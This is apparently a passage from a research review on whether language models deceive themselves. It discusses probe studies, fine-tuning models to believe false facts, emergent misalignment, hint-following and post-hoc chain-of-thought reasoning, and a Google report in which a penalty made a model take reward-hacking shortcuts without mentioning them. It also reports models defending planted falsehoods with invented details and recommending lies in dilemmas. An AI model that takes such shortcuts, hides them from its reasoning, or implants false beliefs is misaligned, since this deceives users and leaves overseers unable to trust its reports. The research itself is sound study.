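Here s is the probe's raw score for a statement, F is the average raw score of false statements, and T is the average for true ones. On the new scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Suppose F is −3 and T is 5. If a claim's raw score rises from −3 to −2.6, the claim moves by 0.4/8, or 0.05, on the new scale. A move of 0.28 would take its raw score from −3 to −0.76, which is closer to the average for false statements than to the average for true ones.

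They also ran two tests of the model's behaviour. In the first, they wrote the false claim into the conversation as if the model had just made it, then said that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, much as Slocum and colleagues asked about bakeries.

For comparison, the researchers used a model that was not playing a character. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. After they trained Llama on bad medical advice, 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none. They then tested it on false statements in 13 categories, from denials of historical atrocities to mistakes about capital cities.

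| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in probe score | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the model usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. It defended 65% of the statements that were true both in the character's time and today, so it was not simply giving in to every challenge. One reason may be that the training barely covered the false beliefs. All 15 characters answered the same 300 questions, such as which smell reminded them of a place, so the questions could not focus on any one character's mistaken theories.

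Character training had a much larger effect on behaviour. The model defended 62% of the falsehoods its character believed but only 13.5% of those the character would have rejected. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. But Sturgeon and colleagues tested both kinds of character model with a system prompt that still specified the character, an instruction the misaligned model did not have. A model that defends the aether when instructed to be Darwin may simply be playing the role better.

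The probe shifts in the table are also not quite comparable. The 0.05 is how far the character's false beliefs rose. The 0.124 also appears in the results as the gap between the rise in those beliefs and the rise in the matched falsehoods at layer 30. At layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, the gap was 0.201. It was 0.04 when they kept the original model's probe and scale, and 0.39 when they kept the probe's direction but recalculated the averages for true and false statements. All three estimates at layer 56 are positive, but they vary so much that it is hard to tell how much character training changed the model's representation of the truth.

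### Falsehoods that suit the character

Sturgeon and colleagues found that even when a model had only a system prompt, the probe scored the falsehoods its character believed as less false than the matched falsehoods. The two sets had scored almost the same before the prompt. This difference complicates their conclusion that role-play is shallow.

With the prompt, raw scores at layer 30 fell by 0.91 for the character's false beliefs, 1.88 for the matched falsehoods and 2.38 for simple truths. Since scores for truths fell too, the drop does not mean that the model had grown more sceptical of false statements. Changing the format of the text can shift all of a probe's scores, so the difference between the character's false beliefs and the matched falsehoods is more informative. That difference is 0.97, which multiplies the probe's odds that a statement is true by about 2.6.

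At layer 56 the gap was 0.86 with the prompt alone and 0.93 with the prompt and fine-tuning, and it was positive for every character. Fine-tuning seems to have added little to the gap. Character training produced a smaller gap, 0.56, although the model defended its claims far more often. The gap is therefore not a good guide to how deeply a model has adopted a role.

The effect may also have less to do with the role than with reading about the past, which may make the model more likely to treat old theories as plausible whichever character it is playing. The biographical questions and answers produced a gap of 0.88. Replacing them with facts from other characters' lives still produced a gap of 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced a gap of 0.33. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, however, only the right character's biography produced a gap.

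The scores are somewhat related to behaviour. Among the characters' false beliefs, the fine-tuned model defended about 7% of those that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one above. Role-play therefore seems to slightly change what the model treats as true, but not nearly enough to make it treat the aether as real.

### A role kept up over a conversation

Role-play can affect probes much more strongly in a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and probed its activations as it processed each answer. When a user announced "opposite day" and the conversation continued with a few reversed answers, the probe began to rate false answers as true. The researchers then fitted a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day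 examples so that reversing the answers would not mislead it.

They then gave the model a conversation in which it had supposedly explained the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. By the end, even the new probe rated false answers about chakras as more truthful than true ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero, but on basic science it fell only from 99% to 95%. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect on the probe, perhaps because it was plainly fiction.

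In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The probe's readings reversed each time the model changed sides. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change of belief. That is reasonable, because beliefs are usually more stable than this. The debaters who drifted towards their assigned side, by contrast, did not switch whenever an opponent spoke. The probe may also have been partly detecting which answer suited the current speaker. Opposite-day examples remove one such confusion, but von Klinski and colleagues found that a probe can pass one test of this kind and fail another.

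These results are hard to reconcile with the small effects that Sturgeon and colleagues found. The conversation itself is a more likely explanation for the difference than where the statements were placed. A model that appears to have defended a claim for several turns has more reason to continue than one that has only read a description of Darwin. Lampinen and colleagues placed the answers in the model's own turn, while Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed each statement in the user's message, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn.

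### Does harmful training change beliefs?

The misaligned model's shift, the largest in the table, is an average across two categories, denying historical atrocities (0.29) and praising those responsible (0.27). Conspiracy theories shifted by 0.16 and ordinary facts by only 0.01. The original model's probe gave an even larger shift for atrocity denial (0.48), so refitting the probe did not produce the effect. Training another model on insecure computer code shifted the same two categories, but by less.

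The amount of training does not explain the difference from role-play either. Sturgeon and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice and another on the same number of answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. The first copy defended its false claims 46% of the time and reasoned from them 91% of the time, compared with 3% and 26% for the second.

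This looks like a change of belief, but the behavioural results, which cover all 13 categories, fit that interpretation less well. The misaligned models often defended mistakes about ordinary facts and reasoned from them, although the probe's output for those facts had hardly changed. Across the categories, the size of the change in the probe's output was not linked to how often the model reasoned from the falsehood. Nor did the model defend all claims more readily, because it defended 56% of false claims but only 35% of true ones, whereas the original model defended true claims more often. Perhaps training on bad advice teaches a model to defend bad answers, whether or not it treats them as true.

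The probe evidence for a change of belief is therefore strongest for atrocity denial, and the high behavioural rates add little to it. Praise for a dictator is also partly a moral judgement, so a probe fitted on plain facts may measure something else there.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their models became more misaligned when they kept more of their belief in the truth. But that study measured belief in the falsehood used for training, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured belief in claims about other subjects. A model trained to give bad medical advice could still represent that advice as bad while coming to represent atrocity denial as less false.

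### Planting a false fact

Slocum and colleagues were not asking their models to play anyone. They wanted to make a model believe a specific falsehood, and they tried this with 24 false facts that differed in plausibility:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- earlier events that did not happen, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022
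- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues described in several paragraphs a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them. They compared fine-tuning with the most convincing of 20 system prompts, and with a technique that edits individual associations stored in the model.

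The edited models did poorly on nearly every test. The prompted models used the false facts in practical tasks and estimates, but often abandoned them when a second model argued against them or when the researchers asked for an answer from first principles. The models trained on documents also used the facts, and usually kept them in both situations. When checking a text for errors, they missed most of the falsehoods.

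Egregiously false facts were the exception. One model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when checking a text that stated it. The probability that the model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question before training accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how firmly it later held the fact, on most measures. Smith and colleagues likewise found that implausible facts are harder to implant. They suspect that whether a belief holds across contexts depends mostly on what it is about, not on how the model acquired it.

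More reasoning did not undo the planted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. It seldom changed its position while reasoning, and when the planted claim was plausible, it more often shifted towards the falsehood than away from it. This may be because little of the training that teaches models to reason rewards them for questioning their own facts.

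Truth probes were less conclusive. An ordinary probe classified most planted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, but it did the same for facts the model had only read in a prompt. The probe therefore could not show whether a belief would survive an argument.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues then planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and searched for any direction that separated true statements from false ones on subjects the probe had not trained on. The new probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all the ones about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Catching a planted fact does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The probe may have detected traces of words expressing surprise, which were unusually common in the documents about false facts.

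### Documents that admit to being false

People usually discount the contents of a document marked as fake. To test whether a model would do the same, Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in egregious false facts but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. When asked, the model could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy, but it apparently did not use this ability during training.

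Telling the model to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained it on conversations in which a system prompt stated that the facts were false and told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer treated the facts as true. Similar conversations without this instruction could plant a fact as well as the documents did, at least when the training covered the user's messages as well as the model's replies.

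Asserting a falsehood during training can therefore change what a model treats as true, but pretending to believe the falsehood seems to prevent this. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training then changes how the model plays a role but not how it usually answers. This is still a hypothesis, because they did not look inside the model for separate mechanisms. It fits the weak commitment of the model that learned to sound like Darwin from 300 answers.

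The variety of the documents also affected how widely the model used the false fact. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions on the false fact about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it used the fact much less in tasks and estimates that depended on it indirectly.

### False facts placed in the prompt

Planting each fact separately takes a lot of resources, so in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed between special tags in its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on documents covering 1,025 facts, most of them false, and put the relevant fact in tags before each document. Then they tested the model on false facts it had never seen.

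An answer counted as showing belief only if the model used the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On indirect questions and estimates, the trained model used most kinds of fact nearly as often as models trained on documents about one fact each. It did worse with events dated after its training data ended, because it tended to cite the prompt as their source.

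The belief was weaker when users challenged it. In one test, the user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the false fact. The trained model kept to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on a single fact kept to it more often. Sutradhar and Roger trained another small model, OLMo 2, in the same way on the false claim that Bill Gates had founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that Apple's own history named Cupertino and 1976, the model attributed the confusion to an invented 2006 rebranding of the company's headquarters.

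A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using the false fact and never mentioning the prompt. This raised the share of conversations in which it stuck to the false fact from 47% to 55%, but made it slightly worse on questions that assumed the true fact. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward may have taught the model to hide its source without strengthening its belief. Their main measure of belief cannot rule this out, because it depends on the behavior they rewarded.

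They therefore also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely. They counted how many of the lens's top ten words at the end of the tagged fact were words like "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model averaged about 0.01 for both, so they found no sign with the lens that the trained model was treating the tagged fact as false.

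But this depended on the tags. When the researchers put other simple falsehoods in the system prompt, the trained models averaged over 0.3 such words without the tags and almost none with them. The model may be treating the tagged fact as true for the length of a conversation, which is enough to shape its reasoning but much less than a lasting belief. A larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, used the facts in about 90% of its answers to simple questions, but attributed them to the prompt so often that at most 20% of its answers counted as belief.

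Sutradhar and Roger also found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became more likely to rate unfamiliar made-up things as real, which bears on the worry that falsehoods weaken a grasp of the truth. The original model gave things the researchers had invented, such as a mineral called orrenite, a 1% chance of being real. The trained models gave them 34% on average. They still recognised real things, and gave famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts only a 6% chance. Training on documents that confidently describe things that don't exist may have taught the models to accept unfamiliar names. The model trained to use tags gave the invented things only a 12% chance.

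### Which training changes more than speech

A prompt to play a character, or 300 answers in the character's voice, mainly changes what a model says. Varied documents that present a plausible falsehood as true also change what it reasons from, even when the prompt doesn't mention the falsehood. The evidence on character training and tagged facts is less conclusive. In both cases, models reason from the falsehoods, but the tests left the character's prompt or the tag in place, so it's unclear whether the models would do so without it.

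Whether training supplies a reason for saying something false, other than believing it, matters more than whether the model itself says it. An instruction to pretend is such a reason, and the model goes back to the truth when the instruction is removed. In Bem's account of the 1959 experiment, the $20 payment was also such a reason. A warning that a document is false supplies no reason to act as if it were true, which may be why the warnings had so little effect.

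A deceiver usually has a reason to lie too, and can tell from the audience when it applies. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' comparison of deliberate lies with a coherent story fits this explanation, but their models had no audience to deceive. A closer test would train a model to praise bad cars to buyers over thousands of conversations, then ask it, with no buyer present, to estimate the dealer's repair bills.

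## Reasoning that justifies an answer already chosen

Documents can plant a false belief in a model, but this is not self-deception, because the model had no motive for adopting the belief. On Mele's account, self-deception requires such a motive but not a hidden true belief, as with the seller who blames the grinding gearbox on cold weather. Reasoning models are a good place to look for something similar, because their written reasoning may show how they treat the evidence.

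Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, use the psychological term "motivated reasoning" for reasoning that works towards an outcome the reasoner wants, for example by stressing the points in its favour and playing down the others. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, where the text does not match how the model reached its answer. If the seller writes down each of his thoughts about the weather, his notes are a faithful record of biased reasoning, and that reasoning may well have convinced him. If the dealer told him to praise the car, he might write an identical page without believing any of it.

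### Answers that follow a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for the difference in models' activations. They gave three small models (Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint towards each option in turn. The hints took three forms:

- a sentence saying that an expert favoured the option
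- an earlier reply choosing the option, which the researchers had written in the model's own turn, followed by a request to explain the reasoning
- a tag in the prompt that marked the option as correct

Suppose a model answers A without a hint. If it also answers A when the hint names A, Mirtaheri and Belkin call the response aligned. If the hint names B, they call the response motivated when the model switches to B and resistant when it stays with A. In one case, Qwen switched from A to B on a science question after a tag marked B as correct, and it gave reasons for B without mentioning the tag. When the hint was a tag or an expert's opinion, the researchers trained and tested their probes only on responses that did not openly mention it.

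The earlier reply produced the most switches and the tag produced the fewest. Models rarely switched to an option that the hint had not named, so the hints did more than make their answers unstable.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict, from a model's activations just before it began to reason, whether it would switch to the hinted option. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across models, question sets and hints. These probes were more flexible than the weighted sums described earlier, and usually did better on the same activations.

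For comparison, another model, GPT-5-nano, read the whole prompt and response and judged whether the answer would have been different without the hint. The comparison included only responses that ended on the hinted option, because any other answer already shows that the model didn't follow the hint. The early probes, which used activations from before the model had written anything, did about as well as GPT-5-nano. Probes trained on activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since GPT-5-nano is a small model working from a description of the task, while the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples.

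The early probe's results don't necessarily show that the model chose its answer first and then argued for it. Among responses that end on the hinted option, motivated and aligned ones differ only in whether the model would have picked that option without the hint. A probe could tell them apart by detecting that the hint conflicts with the answer the model initially favored. It could also predict many switches by detecting that the model is uncertain, even if the model hasn't chosen an answer yet.

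The label "motivated" is also too strong. An expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that is unsure of the answer should give it some weight. Because the hints named every option, some named the right one, and a model that switched from a wrong answer to the right one still counted as motivated. It is also unsurprising that a model defends a reply that appears to be its own when the prompt asks it to explain that reply. The switches show that the text left out an influence on the answer, but not that the model wanted the answer to be true or came to believe something false.

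Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could identify the option named by the hint. When Qwen answered general-knowledge questions with an expert's opinion as the hint, a probe on layer 20 was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning. In the middle, its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, and at the end it was back up to 95%. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. For Qwen and Gemma, probes could identify the hinted option at the end even when the model had resisted it. The hint stayed in the prompt, where the model could consult it at any point, so the dip in the middle doesn't mean that the model had lost it.

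Training can give a model something closer to a motive. Howe and Carroll found that models trained towards goals that conflicted with later instructions wrote plausible justifications for breaking those instructions. But if training has made the forbidden answer likely, a model prompted for reasons could justify that answer without being convinced by its own reasons.

### Whether the text affects the answer

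In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether written reasoning matters by removing or changing it. They used five small models and four kinds of two-option question, without hints. They first showed that a probe could usually predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task. The main exception was the logic puzzles, at 0.69 to 0.88, where the written reasoning improved accuracy most.

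They then took 50 correct answers for each combination and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models could mostly reach the same answers without the written reasoning. But when the researchers inserted a mistake that implied the opposite answer, the models often switched to that answer. On questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, more than half the answers changed in every model, even though reasoning had hardly improved average accuracy on those questions.

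This is the clearest sign so far that text in the place of a model's own reasoning can mislead it. To deceive itself this way, a model would have to write the misleading passage itself and then trust it. These models often trusted the text in their reasoning, but the researchers had introduced the mistake.

Cox and colleagues came closer to that by pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction, towards the wrong answer, as it wrote. This changed answers more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. In some of the changed responses, the model invented a supporting fact, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, it wrote only true statements and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

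When the model's statements were true but didn't support its conclusion, they can hardly have led the model to it, so the text was a poor record of what decided the answer. The invented facts are harder to interpret. After writing that Messi plays basketball, the model may have relied on that claim, or the push may have produced the false statement and the wrong answer separately. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because the researchers kept pushing throughout the response. Stopping the push once the model had written the false statement would be more informative.

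In larger models, the role of the written reasoning depends on how hard the question is. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in *Reasoning Theater*. They interrupted the reasoning at different points to make the model answer at once, and trained probes to predict the eventual answer from the activations so far. On questions that mostly required recall, both methods often found the final answer near the start, well before another model could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. This difference was much larger in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS.

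Writing out unneeded reasoning on an easy question is not self-deception. The model is like a student who knows the answer but shows some working because the exam requires it. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high, the model used up to 80% fewer tokens on the recall questions, with similar accuracy. If models do deceive themselves by writing, they are more likely to do so on hard questions, where the text contributes to the answer and a biased passage could change it.

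### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

During reinforcement learning, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. They give it as an example of why Google does not penalise models' written reasoning.

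Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives these figures for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% over the run. But features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning to this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

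These percentages measure different things. If the 26% rise applied to the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% decline would then come from the model writing less about each shortcut, rather than leaving most of them out.

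The accident looks a little like Trivers's explanation for self-deception, in which penalties for detected deceit favour deceivers who are unaware that they are deceiving. But this penalty applied to words, so a model can avoid it by leaving them out. Similarly, a seller whose boss fines him for writing "gearbox" in his notes will soon stop writing the word, but he will still know just as much about the gearbox.

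Google's figures are compatible with that explanation, but they don't establish it. The model may also have practised the shortcuts until it could take them without working them out in writing, just as the students who practised their lies eventually gave false answers almost as fast as true ones. Or it may have come to treat the shortcuts as proper solutions, which is the only case that could reasonably be described as self-deception. Researchers could test for this by showing the model its solution in a new conversation, with no penalty for admitting a shortcut, and asking whether the solution does what the user wanted. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that the text became a worse record of what the model was doing.

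### What self-deception would look like

For a model to deceive itself through its written reasoning, the justification would have to change the answer it accompanies, later answers that depend on the same claim, and what the model represents internally as true.

A model's earlier answers can influence its later ones. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a model was more likely to keep its original answer when it could see that answer. When the researchers told it that the answer came from another model, seeing the answer made no significant difference. It changed its mind 33.2% of the time when it could see the answer and 31.3% when it could not. The model therefore gave extra weight to an answer it took to be its own. That could be a step towards self-deception, or only a tendency to stay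 consistent in what it says, which a knowing liar also needs.

Written reasons can also prevent a false belief. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested fifteen models for "choice blindness", in which someone accepts as their own a choice they never made. After a model had chosen between two options, the researchers calmly attributed the other choice to it. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this in 1.5% of trials when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, but in 51.7% when the conversation contained only its choice. Removing the reasoning significantly increased acceptance in three other models and reduced it in one, while six nearly always noticed the mistake either way. For some models, the written reasoning serves as a kind of memory, so an inaccurate justification might mislead them later.

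A direct test could begin with a question that a model answers correctly, such as which metal conducts electricity best (silver). Researchers could use reinforcement learning to reward the model for recommending copper to customers and giving reasons. Unlike an expert's opinion, the reward would be no evidence that copper conducts better. The researchers would then end the sales conversation and ask which metal to use for a wire with the lowest possible resistance, whatever the cost. Some copies of the conversation would include the model's justification, and others only its recommendation.

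If the model chose silver for the wire whether or not it could see its justification, the justification was meant only to persuade others. If it chose copper only when it could see the justification, the text had probably misled it. If it chose copper in both cases, the training or the recommendation itself is a more likely cause than the written reasons.

The researchers would also need to fit a truth probe on true and false answers beforehand, then use it to compare the model's activations before and after it wrote the justification. If the score for "silver conducts best" fell and the model's later answers changed with it, that would support self-deception. A fall in the score alone would be weak evidence, because when Lampinen and colleagues probed a model during a debate, the readings reversed each time the model changed sides.

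Smith and colleagues add that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that recommends copper wire while the sales talk is still in its context may just be playing a copper seller. To rule this out, researchers could fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the justifications, without the rewards, and ask about the wire in a new conversation. Slocum and colleagues' results with planted facts suggest that this could work, though it would probably work better with a claim less obviously false than the one about copper.

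## Whether honesty is the default

A deceiver who still knows the truth could tell it at any moment. This encourages the hope that people and models tell the truth by default. But "default" can mean several things. Honest answers might be easier to produce than lies. They might be more stable, so that asking again or rewording the question turns lies into honest answers more often than the reverse. Or they might be what people and models give when they have no incentive to lie.

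One of these can hold without the others. A car seller might find it easier to describe a gearbox truthfully than to lie about it, but still lie to every buyer because the commission is worth the effort. Another might have lied so often that he now lies however a buyer words the question, yet be honest outside work.

The evidence on effort mostly suggests that honesty is the default, since people take longer to lie on instruction than to tell the truth, and models usually use more reasoning tokens. But in most of those experiments the researchers decided when participants would lie, so the results show how hard it is to produce a lie, not how people choose when lying would benefit them.

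### People who have to decide quickly

If honesty comes naturally, people should lie less when they have little time to think. Capraro (2016), in *Does the truth come naturally*, tested this online with 1,013 Americans. Each was assigned to Group 1 or Group 2 and had to report the group's number. Telling the truth earned the participant and a stranger 10 cents each, while lying earned the participant 20 cents and the stranger 9. Participants learned their number only on the screen where they reported it, and had to answer either within five seconds or after at least 30. Of those who had to answer quickly, 56.7% told the truth, compared with 44.2% of those who had to wait.

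Capraro attributes this to habit. In everyday life people mostly deal with the same family, friends and colleagues, so honesty usually benefits them in the long run and becomes automatic. When they have time to think, they notice that they will never meet this stranger again.

The experiment had two problems. Lying raised the total payout from 20 cents to 29, so it was not purely selfish. Also, the screen showed the true number, so people in a hurry may have typed what they saw. *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game* (Capraro, Schulz and Rand, 2018) corrected both problems. Lying now moved five cents from the stranger to the liar, and about half of the 1,389 participants saw the stranger's number instead of their own. If hurried people only copied the screen, those participants should have lied more under time pressure.

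People who were hurried did not lie more than people who waited, but they were not clearly more honest either. Among people who saw their own number, 65.5% of the hurried group told the truth, compared with 56.8% of those who waited. Among those who saw the stranger's number, the figures were 72.5% and 69.7%. The margin of error on that second difference runs from about 4 points more honesty in the waiting group to 10 points more in the hurried group, so the effect could be absent or as large as it was among people who saw their own number.

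Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, had found the opposite. Students rolled a die under a paper cup with a small hole in the top, so that only they could see the result, and higher reports earned more money. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest reports should average 3.5. When students rolled once, the average report was 4.38 if they had eight seconds to answer and 3.42 if they had no time limit. The average would be 4.38 if about 35% of people reported a six whatever they had rolled and the rest reported honestly. In another experiment, students rolled three times but had to report the first roll. Both groups lied, and the hurried group lied more (an average of 4.56 against 3.87). Shalvi and colleagues think that seeing a higher number on a later roll makes it easier to justify reporting it.

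The two games differ in what the time limit prevents. With a die, everyone knows before the clock starts that a six pays best. Capraro's participants knew that lying paid best, but couldn't work out which number was the lie until the clock was running. Capraro designed the game this way to limit that calculation, but some of the honesty under time pressure may therefore reflect how long a lie takes to construct rather than a reluctance to tell one.

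The die experiments also had only 72 usable participants each. *Does Honesty Require Time?* (Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues, 2020) repeated the single-roll version twice, with 428 and 297 people, and time pressure did not increase cheating in either. The first result was about 16 times more likely, and the second about 10 times more likely, if time pressure makes no difference than if it does.

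### Whether it matters who loses

Köbis and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, proposed that the results conflict because a lie about a die loses the experimenter money, while a lie about a group number loses another participant money. They pooled 73 experiments with 12,711 people, all of which tried to make some participants rely on intuition. When the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by 46%. If 30% of people would lie after thinking it over, that means about 38% would lie on impulse. When the victim was another person, intuition made no clear difference.

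On this account, people are inclined both to help themselves and to avoid hurting others, and the two cancel out when a lie has an identifiable victim. That is plausible, but the evidence for it was thin. Only 16 of the experiments had a concrete victim, and the difference between the two kinds of victim just missed statistical significance. Only 14 experiments used time pressure. Thirty tried to wear people down, for instance with a tiring task or a lack of sleep, which may have effects besides making people rely on intuition. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, examined a sample of 286 results and concluded that a high proportion of studies in the field are missing from the published record. Köbis and colleagues reduced this problem by including unpublished work, which made up over 40% of their sample.

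Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, tested the idea directly in a preregistered study of 764 people in China. Participants rolled three dice on their phones and reported the first. Some believed they were sharing ¥7 with another player, who would get less if the participant claimed more.

| | Cheated under time pressure | Cheated with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
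| Another player loses | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| No other player loses | 23.0% | 20.4% |

Time pressure made no clear difference with either kind of victim. People cheated more when another player would lose, contrary to what the theory would imply. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sharing a pot may have felt like a contest. The test was fairly weak, because people without a time limit took only 14 seconds on average, less than four seconds longer than the hurried group. Participants may also have suspected, correctly, that the phone recorded their real roll.

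Some quick falsehoods may not be lies. *Time Pressure Can Squeeze the Truth*, a column about research by the psychologist John Protzko, reports that people are more likely to lie about themselves when they have to answer fast, a result that researchers have repeated five times. But a person who quickly gives a flattering self-description may believe it, as the overconfident participants in Munich seem to have done.

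It is unclear whether people's first impulse is to be honest or to cheat, but there is better evidence that many people resist lying even when it pays. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who can profit from a lie without being caught often lie less than they could, and that a significant fraction turn down as much as €150 for a single lie. It attributes this to people's wish to keep thinking of themselves as moral. Most of this research involves people acting alone, with no risk of punishment, so it is weak evidence of how a seller with colleagues, a sales target and a buyer to face would behave.

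### What models recommend when honesty has a price

In *Think Before You Lie*, Ann Yuan and colleagues gave language models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis. The user can correct the manager and lose a raise, or accept the praise and say nothing. The raise ranged from $1,000 to $100,000. The models had to choose between the two options, either at once or after reasoning for up to 64 sentences. Most of the models were small open ones from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families.

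When the models answered immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, though less strongly when they had more to lose by being honest. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally made them more so. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash, the one larger commercial model, more honest, but the amount of reasoning made little difference.

One possible explanation is that the models' reasoning produces good arguments for honesty. To test this, Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the reasoning of Gemma 3 27B, cut off just before it revealed the decision, and asked it to predict the decision. Half of the samples ended in honesty and half in deception. Gemini correctly predicted 97% of the honest endings but only 53% of the deceptive ones, a rate they describe as no better than chance.

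The reasoning contained a good deal of information about the decision, more than that description suggests. A coin toss would get half of the deceptive endings right, but it would also get half of the honest ones wrong, and Gemini got only 3% of those wrong. In a sample of 100 honest and 100 deceptive endings, it would have predicted deception 56 times and been right 53 times. Gemini often missed a turn to deception that came after an even-handed list of pros and cons. In one such case, a babysitter had secretly given a chicken sandwich to the hungry child of strict vegetarians. Gemma weighed the options at length and then recommended that the babysitter claim to have eaten the sandwich.

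When Yuan and colleagues instead cut the reasoning off after 1,000 words, Gemini predicted 70 to 81% of the deceptive endings in three models and 93 to 99% of the honest ones. Some of those texts probably revealed the decision, so the higher figures don't come from a fair test either. But deceptive endings were harder to predict in every model.

### Are honest answers more stable?

Yuan and colleagues then reworded the dilemmas, had the models write their reasoning again, and added random noise to the activations while the models reasoned. With each of these three changes, deceptive answers became honest at a higher rate than honest answers became deceptive.

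This sounds like strong evidence that honesty is more stable, but for repeated answers it follows from honesty being more common. Suppose that a model answers every dilemma twice, and that a share h of its answers are honest. Neither answer is special, so pairs that go from deceptive to honest should be as common as pairs that go the other way. If each makes up a share x of all pairs, then

deceptive answers that flip = x / (1 − h)

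honest answers that flip = x / h

With h at 0.8 and x at 0.1, half of the deceptive answers flip but only an eighth of the honest ones. A model that chose tea over coffee 80% of the time would show the same pattern, but this wouldn't mean that its preference for tea was inherently more stable. Rewording should have a similar effect if the original wording was chosen arbitrarily. To show that honesty has some further stability, researchers would have to compare honest and deceptive answers that the model was equally likely to give.

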